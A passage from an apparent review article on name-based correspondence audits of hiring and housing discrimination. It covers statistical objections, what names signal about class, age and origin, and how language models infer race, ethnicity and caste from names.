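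Researchers have also sent matched enquiries to landlords. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) combined 2,928 estimates from hiring and rental audits published between 2000 and 2024. The racial and ethnic gap in positive replies was about 15% larger in hiring than in renting, or about 7% larger after correcting for publication bias. Discrimination by social origin was stronger in housing.

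### From a gap in replies to discrimination by race

What a correspondence audit estimates is narrower than "the effect of race". If the researchers have one list of White names and one of Black names, the estimate is

effect = average over employers of [P(reply | name from the White list) − P(reply | name from the Black list)]

The averages cover the names on the lists and the employers in the sample. They measure replies, and not job offers or wages. To conclude from a gap that employers discriminated by race, one needs four premises:

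1. The names caused the difference in replies. Random assignment and a large sample establish this.
2. Employers perceived the group that the researchers intended. Bertrand and Mullainathan's street survey supports this premise, although its respondents weren't recruiters. Some employers may have overlooked a name or misread it, in which case the gap understates the effect of perceived race.
3. Employers reacted to race and not to an accompanying signal such as class. If class were the cause, Black names more common among children of less educated mothers should have received fewer callbacks. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite tendency in all four groups of names, though it was never statistically significant. This test compares names within a group, so it cannot exclude a class association that all the Black names share.
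4. Treating applicants differently because of their perceived race is discrimination, whatever the motive. Kline and colleagues note that US law takes this view: an employer whose decision to contact someone depends on perceived race has engaged in disparate treatment, even if the employer was trying to predict productivity.

The fourth premise covers even an employer who wants a fixed share of Black interviewees and turns some away because too many applied. Bertrand and Mullainathan thought this was an unlikely explanation for the callback gap. Black people are under-represented among applicants for managerial jobs, so such employers should have favoured them for those jobs, but the gap was the same as for other jobs.

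The result may not generalise to all Black applicants or all jobs. Most Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black first name, so the experiments provide little evidence about how employers treat a Black applicant named Robert. The experiments also leave out jobs that people find through friends, because they use vacancies from newspaper advertisements and company websites.

### The unequal-variance objection

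Heckman and Siegelman's most technical objection applies even to a perfectly executed correspondence audit. Suppose an employer calls back every applicant whose quality seems to exceed some threshold. The résumé reveals part of that quality, and the employer must guess the rest. If the hidden part varies more in one group than in the other, callback rates will differ even if the employer expects it to be equally good on average in both.

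Neumark writes the model like this:

P(reply | White) = Φ((βX − c) / σ_W)

P(reply | Black) = Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ_B)

X is the applicant's qualifications on the résumé, β is their value to the employer, and c is the threshold. σ_W and σ_B are the spread of hidden quality among white and Black applicants. Φ uses the normal distribution to convert a distance from the threshold into a probability. γ is the penalty for being Black, which is negative if the employer discriminates and zero otherwise.

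If γ is zero and every résumé falls 1.3 units short of the threshold, then with σ_W = 1 and σ_B = 0.86 the reply rates are 9.7% for White applicants and 6.5% for Black applicants. These rates almost exactly match Bertrand and Mullainathan's result, without any penalty for race. Because the résumés alone are too weak to earn a call, the group with more exceptional people gets more calls. If the résumés were 1.3 units above the threshold, the rates would be 90% and 93%, and the same employer would appear to favour Black applicants.

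Neumark's correction uses résumés of different quality. An extra qualification changes the quantity inside Φ by β/σ, so it has less effect in the group with the larger hidden spread, σ. If employers value the qualification equally in both groups, the ratio of its two effects gives the ratio of the spreads, and researchers can then estimate γ separately.

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, qualifications helped Black applicants less than White applicants, which implies that unobserved qualifications vary more among Black applicants. Neumark's estimates of the ratio of the two spreads, σ_B/σ_W, range from 1.15 to 1.41, although none differs significantly from 1. Since the résumés were probably below the threshold for a callback, a larger spread would have helped Black applicants and hidden some of the discrimination. Neumark estimates that the racial penalty alone lowers callback rates by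 5 to 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 in the ordinary analysis, but the uncertainty is large.

Neumark's correction assumes that employers value qualifications equally for Black and white applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers may stop reading when they see a Black name, which would itself be discrimination. Qualifications would then help Black applicants less for a reason unrelated to how much unobserved qualities vary within each group. Neumark tests whether all the qualifications lose value in the same proportion, but an employer who stops reading ignores all of them, so the test might miss this behavior.

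*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) applied the correction to the ten studies with suitable data. The housing results held up. In the labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A loss of significance is weaker evidence against the original result than a change of sign, because the correction makes estimates much less precise. In Neumark's reanalysis of the Boston and Chicago data, the standard error of the corrected racial penalty was about six times that of the uncorrected gap.

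The objection seems to be mainly a problem for claims about the size of discrimination, since the gap may depend on how strong the researchers made the résumés. It is less of a problem for the claim that employers use race at all. An employer who calls more White applicants because their hidden quality varies more is still treating individuals differently by race. Neumark replies that, as far as he knows, legal scholars do not regard this as discrimination, and that the difference in treatment may disappear among real applicants, whose qualifications vary more widely.

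### Dislike and statistical guessing

Economists distinguish two main reasons for discrimination. In taste-based discrimination, employers, co-workers or customers dislike dealing with members of a group. In statistical discrimination, an employer uses group membership to guess something the application does not show, such as reliability. Either could produce the average gap in callbacks.

Adding information to applications can help show whether employers discriminate out of dislike or because they are guessing about what they cannot see. If they are guessing, more information should narrow the gap. Veit, Arnu and colleagues (2021), in *The “Big Two” in Hiring Discrimination*, tested this with 13,162 employers in five European countries, adding signals of competence and warmth to some applications. Competence signals raised invitation rates slightly, but neither kind reduced ethnic discrimination.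 In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the gap was wider for better résumés, which is hard to explain if employers used race as a substitute for missing information about skill. Dislike doesn't easily explain it either, because employers lose more by rejecting a stronger candidate.

Another approach is to compare where the gap is largest. Kline and colleagues found larger gaps in industries whose jobs involve more social interaction, as one would expect if employers cater to customers' prejudices. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no such pattern. Devos and colleagues suggest that dislike matters more in hiring because employees and employers spend so much time together, and that landlords discriminate by social origin because they worry about unpaid rent. They present this only as a plausible interpretation. *Different names, different discrimination?* describes the evidence on mechanisms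 as mixed.

US law prohibits discrimination whether it comes from dislike of a group or from guesses about its members, so a finding of unequal treatment does not depend on the motive. The motive does matter when choosing a remedy, because more detailed applications might reduce guessing but would not reduce dislike.

### Whether race can vary on its own

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu raise a more basic objection. An experiment meant to measure the effect of race seems to assume that race is a separate trait that could change while everything else about a person stayed the same. They argue that race is a social category, made up partly of the neighbourhoods, schools, names and histories that people associate with it. Without these, little would be left for "race" to mean, so removing them all would not produce the same person with a different race.

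A Black engineer's résumé might list a historically Black college and a Black professional association. If a researcher changes only the name, to Greg Baker, an employer may find the résumé odd, but if the researcher also replaces the college and association, the two applications no longer match. To decide what counts as "the same résumé", the researcher therefore has to judge which features are part of race and which are separate qualifications.

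The usual reply is that a correspondence audit changes the name on an application, and hence what an employer perceives, rather than anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. That effect is well defined, and an employer can respond to a name even if Lakisha could not possibly have been White.

This reply justifies the experiment, but not every description of it. If employers assume that Lakisha grew up poor, a statistician might treat class as a confounder and try to remove its effect. But if Kohler-Hausmann and Hu are right, that assumption may itself be part of how employers treat Black people. Data can't settle that question, so researchers should say which associations they count as part of the group effect and which they try to exclude.

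### From employers to language models

Language models are in some ways much easier to audit than employers. An employer would notice the same résumé under two names, so Kline and colleagues varied the applications and left a day or two between pairs. A model that starts each conversation afresh cannot compare one application with another, so a researcher can give it exactly the same text with each name, thousands of times, at little cost. The researcher can then measure how much the name changes the response for a single résumé and a single pair of names, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had to average over many résumés and names.

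But the economic setting is different for language models. A callback commits an employer to spending time on an applicant, while a model's score matters only if someone acts on it. Employers who reject good candidates out of prejudice also lose money, and economists since Gary Becker have argued that competition should therefore limit discrimination. Kline and colleagues did find smaller racial gaps at more profitable firms. A model earns no profits, so any competitive pressure has to act on the companies that build or use it.

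Applicants can also avoid a prejudiced employer by applying elsewhere, which helps them most when discrimination is concentrated in a few firms. Applying elsewhere would help much less if many employers screened applications with the same model.

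## What a name conveys besides race, ethnicity and gender

An auditor who replaces Emily with Lakisha in a prompt wants to change only the perceived race. But the swap may also change other things the name suggests, such as class, age or birthplace. If it does, a difference between the model's outputs for the two names is not necessarily an effect of race.

### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a text information equivalent if readers form the same background beliefs from both. Background beliefs are beliefs about relevant features other than the factor under study. In an experiment with names, let Z = 1 if reader i sees a Black name and Z = 0 if the same reader sees a White one. The requirement is

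Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every reader i

where B stands for background beliefs, such as whether the applicant grew up poor. Randomly assigning names to résumés doesn't guarantee this, because it balances what the résumés state and not what readers infer from them.

The requirement can fail even when readers reason correctly. Someone who knows that Black Americans have lower average incomes will, by Bayes' rule, lower their estimate of an applicant's income on seeing the name Lakisha. To detect this, Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask readers about things that the experimental change shouldn't affect. In their main example, 3,080 Americans read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Those who read that it was a democracy were more likely to believe that it had been rich, mostly Christian and mostly White ten years earlier. Asking respondents to treat the case as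 abstract didn't reduce these differences.

Dafoe and colleagues also ran a placebo test with names, using a fictional welfare applicant called, for example, Emily or Latoya. The name changed what respondents believed about the applicant's background. When the text also rated the applicant as a poor or excellent worker, most of these effects shrank, including those on beliefs about work experience and criminal convictions. But the name still affected whether respondents thought the applicant grew up poor and would soon have another child.

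### How clearly a name signals race

Names also differ in how well they convey race or ethnicity. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 US respondents to type the race or ethnicity they associated with first names drawn from a set of 200. The names came from New York birth records, which include the mother's race and education, so Gaddis could choose names that were equally common among Black families but differed in class. About 92% of children named DaQuan or Jabari have Black mothers, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had attended college, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'.

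The table shows the percentage of responses that matched the race Gaddis intended. The education rows rank names separately within each race.

| | Black first names | White first names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mothers' education: lowest quarter | 91.8 | 64.0 |
| Mothers' education: middle half | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| Mothers' education: highest quarter | 59.5 | 75.7 |
| No surname | 75.0 | 87.3 |
| Surname typical of the same race | 82.5 | 92.4 |
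| Black name with White surname, or the reverse | 66.5 | 67.9 |

Respondents recognised names as Black much more often when the names were popular with less educated Black mothers. More than 95% identified DaShawn and Tanisha as Black when the names were paired with a Black surname. Names popular with more educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less recognisable as Black.

This can make an audit appear to find class prejudice where none exists. Suppose employers ignore class but call back applicants they perceive as Black 4 percentage points less often. If 92% of employers recognise a name as Black, the audit will find a gap of about 3.7 points, but if only 60% do, it will find a gap of 2.4. DaShawn would get fewer callbacks than Jalen because more employers perceived him as Black. Bertrand and Mullainathan's test for class compared names within each race, so it could have this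 problem, but they had dropped the least recognisable Black names, and their results pointed slightly in the opposite direction.

Weak signals may also explain why some audits disagree. Gaddis describes three that studied for-profit college degrees at about the same time and in many of the same cities, but reached different conclusions about race. The one that found no racial discrimination combined ordinary or White first names with Black surnames. In Gaddis's survey, two-thirds of respondents perceived such combinations as White, so many employers in that audit probably didn't realize that an applicant was supposed to be Black. Of the 89 audits Gaddis found that used names to signal race, fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names.

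### Class, birthplace and age

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 respondents judged 1,000 full names. In three of the surveys, respondents estimated the education and income of a person with each name. Their estimates were highest for White and Asian names, lower for Black names and lowest for Hispanic names. These respondents had already answered a question about race, which could have prompted them to think in stereotypes. But a fourth survey found a similar pattern when it asked about class instead of education and income, without asking about race first. Some names were exceptions, such as a few White names that respondents placed below the middle class, but most of the White and Black names did not overlap in perceived class.

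Landgrave and Weller (2021), in *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, tested both how people perceive names and how officials respond to them. About 65 survey respondents rated each of twelve men's names, and the table shows the percentage who chose each answer for six of those names.

| Name | Intended group | Perceived as that group | Working class | Naturalised citizen or non-citizen |
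| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethan Miller | White | 91 | 12 | 16 |
| Nicholas Smith | White | 86 | 17 | 22 |
| Kobe Jefferson | Black | 82 | 22 | 9 |
| Jamal Gaines | Black | 85 | 45 | 20 |
| Joe Garcia | Hispanic | 80 | 23 | 40 |
| Michael Gonzalez | Hispanic | 82 | 40 | 48 |

Respondents recognised Kobe Jefferson and Jamal Gaines as Black about equally often, but were twice as likely to think Jamal was working class. They often assumed that people with Hispanic surnames were immigrants, even when their first names were English. Changing the first name from Joe to Jose raised the share who thought the person was not a citizen by a further 19 percentage points.

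Landgrave and Weller then used the twelve names to email 4,460 US state legislators, posing as students who wanted help registering to vote. The reply rate was 2.9 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of survey respondents who saw a name as low class. When they took perceived race, class, gender and migrant status into account together, the association with class stayed about the same, the small penalty for Black names disappeared, and the penalty for Hispanic names doubled. This suggests that Jamal Gaines lost replies because of his perceived class rather than his race, but with only twelve names, one or two unusual ones could produce this result regardless of how many emails were sent.

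Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, used a large audit to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else. Crabtree and colleagues cite the study as evidence that signals of class did not influence the recipients. So it is fairly clear that people associate names with class when asked to in surveys, but much less clear that this association drives their decisions.

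The strength of the association is uncertain. In *What Age Is in a Name?*, Johfre (2020) asked 830 Americans about 228 first names and found that the names only weakly signaled whether a person's parents had attended college. This may be because parents' education is a narrower measure than class. The direction agreed with the other surveys, since respondents expected more educated parents for names they perceived as White.

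Age was a much stronger signal. Respondents' average guess ranged from 16 for Cayden to 66 for Deloris. They tended to perceive older-sounding names as White, and Leroy was the only clearly Black name whose bearer they thought was over 40. Johfre also found that Bertrand and Mullainathan's Black names seemed significantly younger on average than their White names. The average guess was about 32 for both Emily and Lakisha, but 39 for Greg and 30 for Jamal. Bertrand and Mullainathan had chosen all of these names from births in the same few years, so names given in the same period can still suggest different ages. Their résumés included work histories, which probably limited any effect of perceived age on callbacks.

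*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a public database that researchers can use to check such differences. It contains ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 other characteristics. These characteristics vary widely even among names of the same race and gender.

*Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics of a Representative Set of German First Names* provides similar ratings of 2,000 names. Most of the names that respondents rated highest for intelligence and competence were male, while all of the top names for warmth and attractiveness were female. Warmth may not be a signal separate from gender here, since people might associate it with these names only because they associate it with women.

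### Class as a confounder or as part of race

The same problem arises with class and race. Suppose landlords reply to Black applicants 4 percentage points less often than to White applicants of the same perceived class, and each step down in perceived class lowers any applicant's reply rate by 2 points. Suppose also that landlords perceive Black applicants as one step lower in class just because they are Black, and that the researcher's Black names happen to suggest a class half a step below that of Black names in general. The researcher will then measure a gap of 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points.

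The last point comes from the researcher's choice of names, and nobody would want to count it as racial discrimination. Researchers disagree about the 2 points that Black applicants lose because landlords assume they are poorer. According to Crabtree and colleagues, some regard class as a confounder and want to measure only the 4 points. Others think the assumption about class is one of the ways racial discrimination works, so removing it would hide part of what they are trying to measure. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's argument that race is partly made up of such associations supports this second view. Crabtree and colleagues don't consider either view definitively correct, and recommend that researchers decide in advance which effect they want to estimate.

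For an audit of whether a landlord or a model treats people differently by race, the 6-point gap seems the better measure, since the treatment is unequal whatever the motive. The 4-point figure is more useful for choosing a remedy, because proof of income might remove the other 2 points but not these 4. The other things a name signals don't invalidate audits, but they make it wrong to attribute every gap purely to racial dislike.

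### Matching names, stating class and using many names

One remedy is to choose names that suggest the same class. In Landgrave and Weller's ratings, Kobe Jefferson is much closer in perceived class to Nicholas Smith than Jamal Gaines is. But with only about 65 ratings per name, each percentage could easily be off by 10 points. Matching can also weaken the racial signal, because Black names with more educated bearers are harder to recognise as Black. Adding a Black surname partly makes up for this. In the landlord example, perfect matching would reduce the gap to 4 points, because offsetting the landlords' assumption requires Black names that sound better off than most. Matching therefore suits researchers who regard class as a confounder.

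Another remedy is to state in the text the person's class or a close substitute, such as education. Crabtree and colleagues tested this in their fifth survey by telling 1,858 respondents what degree a named person had. Respondents still placed Black people in a lower class than White people with the same high school diploma or state university degree. An Ivy League degree narrowed the difference considerably but did not eliminate it. A résumé already gives education and work history, so résumé audits should have less of this problem than audits that send a short email. Dafoe and colleagues point out that adding too much detail can make a text implausible.

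When the recipients are people, the order of the information also matters. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* explains that recipients may see an email sender's name before opening the email, but read the message only afterwards. Recipients who ignore the email because of the name never see the information meant to equalise perceived class. This is much less of a problem with language models, which process the whole prompt before they begin to answer.

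Researchers can also use many names, which reduces the effect of any one name's peculiarities but doesn't remove associations that most of a group's names share. If respondents think that nearly all the Black names on a list belong to poorer people, a longer list will have the same problem. Researchers therefore still need to measure what the names convey.

### Signals peculiar to language models

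Survey ratings measure how people perceive a name, but a model may have learned different associations from its training text. An auditor can run a placebo test on the model itself by asking it to guess the age, class and birthplace of someone with each name. The check is partial because the model's answers may not reflect the associations that affect its other outputs.

The number of tokens a name is split into has no close counterpart for a human reader, and it overlaps with both race and frequency. Wolfe and Caliskan found in 2021 that White men's names were the most frequent in training text, which helps explain why tokenizers often keep them whole. Training text also contains fewer examples of how writers use rare names. A researcher who combines lists of first names and surnames could accidentally produce the name of someone famous, such as Michael Jackson.

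In 2023, An and Rudinger tried to separate the effect of a name's token count from the effects of race and gender, using BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, another early model. They gave the models multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which the person's name should not affect the answer. For each name, they measured how often a model chose wrong answers containing a certain word. When the name was Nichelle, for example, BERT chose wrong answers containing "violent" in 183 of 5,457 cases. They repeated this for hundreds of words to build a profile of each of 686 names, then tested whether the profiles alone were enough to distinguish two sets of names.

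With BERT, An and Rudinger could usually tell the groups of names apart almost perfectly. The profiles of Black women's names differed from those of White women's names even when every name was a single token, so token count could not explain that difference. But the profiles of Black women's names with one token also differed from those with three, so race and gender could not explain all the differences. Some of the apparent effect of token count may come from how rare the names are, which An and Rudinger did not hold fixed. The results for the other two models were weaker. Retraining BERT on questions in which names from every group appeared equally often hardly helped, which suggests that BERT had picked up the associations in pre-training.

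More recent evidence suggests that names also convey age and popularity. Bhetwal and colleagues gave five small open models a sentence with a blank and asked which of two first names fitted better, collecting 300,000 answers. The names came from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. The models tended to prefer names that were female, older, more popular and more often White. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. All five models preferred popular names, but in two of them the estimated effect of race was close to zero and slightly favoured names that are less often White. In an audit that compared common White names with rarer Black names, an effect of popularity could therefore be mistaken for one of race.

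The preference for older names is harder to interpret as bias, because many of the sentences were about things like pensions, taxes and 45th birthdays, and someone celebrating a 45th birthday is more likely to have a name from the 1980s. The order of the names mattered more than any of their characteristics, and every model strongly favoured whichever name came first. Bhetwal and colleagues randomised the order, so this should not have favoured one group, but the order effect suggests that many answers had little to do with the names. Token count made no visible difference, which doesn't necessarily contradict An and Rudinger, because very popular names probably vary little in token count.

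Even when a name clearly changes a model's output, the change may not be specific to names. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, investigated this with ColBERTv2, a model that ranks documents in a search. It represents each token in the query and the document as a list of numbers. For each query token, it finds the most similar document token, and then it adds up these best matches:

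score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is query token i, dⱼ is document token j, and the product measures their similarity. For the query "Who is an experienced doctor?", a short profile scored 2.47 with the name Neha and 2.72 with the name Jasmine. Because the score is a sum, Kong could calculate how much each query token contributed to the difference.

Across 55,440 name swaps, built from 60 names, function tokens such as "who" and "is" changed 1.44 times as much as "experienced" and the name of the profession. To check whether this pattern was specific to identity, Kong ran a smaller comparison that included other kinds of replacement. The ratio was 1.39 for names and 1.59 for invented strings of letters. Invented strings also changed the total score slightly more than names did, by 14% on average compared with 11%. Kong used only five pairs for each kind of replacement, so the results cannot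 show that the model treats names like any other unfamiliar text, but they give no reason to think that the pattern is specific to identity.

Kong also tried to predict each name's effect on the function tokens from the other 59 names. Race and gender together explained 11% of the variation, short letter sequences explained 13%, and both combined explained 19%. Spelling and group membership overlap, so these figures can't separate their effects. For example, DaShawn and DaQuan share both their first letters and a racial association.

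Chatbot auditors could add similar controls, including swaps between two names from the same group. If replacing Emily with an invented name changes a salary estimate as much as replacing it with Lakisha does, the Lakisha result is only weak evidence that the model responded to race.

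## What language models can infer from a name when asked

The simplest way to find out what a model associates with a name is to ask it. If its answers, called elicited inferences, are usually right, the model must have learned how names relate to groups, but it may not use these associations when it isn't asked about them.

### Classifying American voters

In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested six models on voters from Florida and North Carolina, where voter files record self-reported race. Each state's sample had 10,000 voters, split equally among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Each prompt gave the model a voter's name and county and a list of racial categories to choose from, but no worked examples or surname table.

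Dasanaike compared the models with BISG, which used each voter's surname and county. A follow-up from October 2026, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, added a fairer comparison with a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names. The table shows recall in Florida (the percentage of each group labeled correctly) and overall accuracy in both states.

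| Method | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | All, Florida | All, North Carolina |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 81.7 | 92.3 | 72.8 | 83.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 72.2 | 91.6 | 61.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 92.6 | 62.4 | 76.2 | 78.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 90.9 | 59.3 | 90.3 | 57.3 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.6 | 48.9 | 91.4 | 51.2 | 70.5 | 74.1 |
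| GLM-4.7-Flash | 70.1 | 43.1 | 94.9 | 40.5 | 62.3 | 72.3 |
| BISG, surname and county | 86.8 | 48.8 | 88.8 | 48.5 | 68.2 | 68.9 |
| BISG with first and middle names | 91.5 | 67.0 | 93.1 | 60.4 | 78.0 | 78.4 |

Every model correctly identified at least 90% of Florida's Hispanic voters as Hispanic, but the share of Black voters identified as Black ranged from 43% to 82% across models. Black and White Americans share so many surnames that a model has to rely mostly on first and middle names to tell them apart, and Google's Gemini was much better at this than the smaller models.

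The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, "up to 84.7%", and compares it with 68.2% for BISG, but the two numbers come from different samples. Gemini scored 84.7% on a subsample of 300 Florida voters, on which BISG scored 79.8%. The fair comparison on the full Florida sample is 83.8% against 68.2% for BISG, or against 78.0% when BISG uses the same names.

Dasanaike also removed parts of the prompt. Removing the county lowered Gemini's accuracy in Florida by only one point, to 82.8%, when it had the full name, but by six points, from 76.0% to 69.7%, when it had only the surname. This is probably because the county and the first name both help to separate Black from White voters with the same surname. GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the weaker models, was more accurate without the county (70.7%) than with it (62.3%).

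### Why balanced samples make BISG look worse

Overall accuracy is an average of the recalls, weighted by the size of each group:

accuracy = Σᵣ (share of the sample in group r) × (recall for group r)

Each group makes up 25% of Dasanaike's samples. BISG takes the local population into account, so it favors the largest local group when a surname is ambiguous. That guess is usually right in a real county with a White majority but often wrong in these samples, where three in four people are not White.

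Dasanaike and Imai's counts for the two states imply that about 67% of voters in these four groups are White, 18% Black, 13% Hispanic and 2% Asian. When each method's recall is averaged over the two states and weighted by these shares, accuracy rises from 69% to 79% for standard BISG and from 78% to 86% for BISG with first and middle names, but only from 84% to 86% for Gemini. Gemini, the best of the six models, would therefore be about as accurate on a real electorate as the better version of BISG. BISG would also normally use a smaller area than a county, which should make it more accurate still.

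Gemini still does better on the balanced samples because it recognises more Black and Asian voters, though it also mislabels more White ones. The balanced samples are more relevant to someone auditing a model, because a name-swap audit depends on whether the model can recognise a Black name, not on how many White voters live in Florida.

Language models also share some of BISG's bias by income. Dasanaike found that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in North Carolina's poorest areas and over 65% in its richest, while Gemini's errors had no statistically significant relationship with income. The follow-up measured how often each method labelled Black voters as White in four states, and found a smaller improvement. The relationship with income was roughly half as strong for Gemini as for BISG in North Carolina, Alabama and South Carolina, but no weaker in Florida. It was no weaker for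 Hispanic voters either, because those with White-sounding names tend to live in wealthier areas, and removing the address from the calculation can't fix an error that comes from the names.

### How the wording changes the answer

The follow-up ran 35 models on balanced samples of 2,000 voters in each of the four states. Thirty beat standard BISG in every state. With reasoning at its lowest setting, only Gemini 3.8 Flash also beat BISG with first and middle names in every state.

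Newer models were not reliably better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored below the much older GPT-4o in all four states. Extra reasoning raised accuracy by about two points for some models and lowered it sharply for others. GPT-5.4 mini classified 73% of voters correctly with reasoning switched off, but only 33% with high reasoning, when it labelled 91% of the sample as White. Half of the sample was Hispanic or Asian, so it must have labelled most of those voters as White too. A model might reasonably choose "White" more often for ambiguous names because most of the population is White, but that can't fully explain this result.

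Prompt wording mattered as much. GPT-4o scored 74.9% on the Florida sample with the standard prompt and 7.2% with a minimal one that gave little more than the name and location. With the minimal prompt, 1,842 of its 2,000 responses fell outside the permitted categories, including some refusals. An auditor who tried only that prompt would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o lacked the information. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an association, unless the auditor has tried several prompts.

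### Groups outside the United States

If models have learned which names belong to which groups, they should be more accurate for groups with more distinctive names. Lebanon's voter registry can be used to check this for religious sects. The follow-up sampled 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects, so random guessing would be right 14% of the time. Gemini named the correct sect for 66.5% of the voters, and the other models scored between 45% and 56%. Gemini identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are highly distinctive, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians.

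India allows a cleaner comparison, because the same caste categories appear in places with different naming customs. Gemini sorted people by name into four official categories: Scheduled Castes (historically disadvantaged Dalit communities), Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities), Other Backward Classes and the general category. It was right for 75.3% of names in land records from Bihar, where many people have a caste surname such as Paswan or Chamar. It was right for 57.7% of village council heads in Rajasthan, whose names contain fewer caste markers. It correctly identified 93.3% of the Scheduled Caste members in the Bihar data and 56.0% of those in the Rajasthan data.

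When names are ambiguous, models tend to choose the largest group. Gemini labeled 24.7% of a sample of Ugandan voters as Baganda, the largest ethnic group, compared with 16.5% in the census. In Costa Rica, where most Indigenous people have Spanish names, it put the Indigenous share at 0.2% instead of 2.4%.

A researcher without self-reported data can roughly estimate how well names indicate a group by checking whether different models agree. The follow-up compared three models in pairs. In Florida, two models gave a voter the same label 86% of the time on average, and the three models' average accuracy was 75%. In Rajasthan, average agreement was 31% and average accuracy was 35%. Across eight such settings, the ranking by agreement almost exactly matched the ranking by accuracy.

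### Whether the models memorised the voters

North Carolina posts its voter file online, with names and races. A model trained on the file might recall that a particular voter is Black, which would not show whether it can infer race from an unfamiliar name. The follow-up tests for this recall in several ways.

One way to test for memorisation is to use voter files that were never online. Alabama charges about $37,000 for its file, and South Carolina restricts bulk access. Gemini's lead over standard BISG was about 10 points in Alabama and 11 in South Carolina, almost the same as in North Carolina, where memorisation would have been easiest.

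Another way to test for memorisation is to use people who registered too late to be in the training data. Gemini correctly classified 81.8% of 400 North Carolinians who first registered in 2025, compared with 84.5% of 400 who had registered by 2010. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest benefit from memorisation.

Dasanaike also built synthetic voters by shuffling first names, middle names and surnames among people of the same race. Gemini was slightly more accurate on these than on the real names, with 84.5% against 82.0% in North Carolina and 84.2% against 83.2% in Florida, probably because shuffling breaks up hard cases. For example, a Hispanic voter with an English surname is more likely than other Hispanic voters to have an English first name too. Some synthetic names may belong to real people, but recalling individual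 records cannot explain why accuracy held up.

About 11% of the sampled voters in Florida and North Carolina had rare surnames that were missing from the 2010 census list. Gemini labelled 86.5% of these voters correctly, slightly more than for common surnames, while BISG's accuracy fell to 42.9%.

Together these tests are strong evidence that Gemini generalises from names. Results for public figures are weaker evidence, because Gemini may have recognised the person. It distinguished Scheduled Caste from Scheduled Tribe members of India's parliament with 99.2% accuracy, but news stories and reference works often mention a politician's community. It scored 90.4% on US local officials when given their city and 81.4% without it. The city may have helped it identify the official, or may just have indicated the makeup of the local population.

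### Whether models read names as auditors intend

An audit requires the model to infer the group the researcher intended. Keita and colleagues checked this for the résumés in their hiring study. They gave four models 504 résumé versions and asked for the applicant's race or ethnicity, allowing "cannot tell" as an answer. They presented each version once as a full profile and once as only an honorific and name. The table gives percentages of all answers.

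| Intended group | Identified from name only | Identified from full profile | "Cannot tell" from name only | "Cannot tell" from full profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arab | 93.5 | 100.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Hispanic | 83.9 | 99.7 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| Asian | 81.2 | 99.1 | 18.8 | 0.6 |
| Black | 45.8 | 98.5 | 52.1 | 0.6 |
| Native American | 42.3 | 48.2 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| White | 30.4 | 7.7 | 69.3 | 86.9 |

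The models easily identified Black applicants from their full profiles, mainly because the profiles listed affiliations as well as a name. From the name alone, the models identified fewer than half of the Black applicants as Black, but they got gender right in 99.9% of their answers.

The models identified only 8% of the full White profiles as White, a lower rate than for White names alone. The affiliations in these profiles were a university alumni network, local volunteer mentoring and "education at majority-population institutions", which hardly point to any group. Keita and colleagues therefore treat the White versions as unmarked. A gap between their White and Black versions is a difference between a Black applicant and someone whose race the model would not state, which is slightly different from what an auditor might assume.

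The models may have answered "cannot tell" even when the name gave them some information. Dasanaike's prompt did not offer that answer, and most models labelled nearly 90% of White voters in Florida as White. If three-quarters of the people with some name are White, "White" is the best answer to a forced choice, but "cannot tell" is a sensible answer when the prompt allows it. A forced choice measures which group the model rates most likely. Allowing "cannot tell" measures whether the model will name that group, which can depend on its confidence or on a tendency to decline.

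Models recognized race from names much more clearly in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models treat people differently in hiring, lending and medical decisions. Four models identified the intended race every time from 30 full names, such as Greg Walsh, Lakisha Washington and Jose Rodriguez, many with first names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. These names are probably easier than Keita and colleagues' because the Black first names are very distinctive and come with surnames like Washington and Jefferson.

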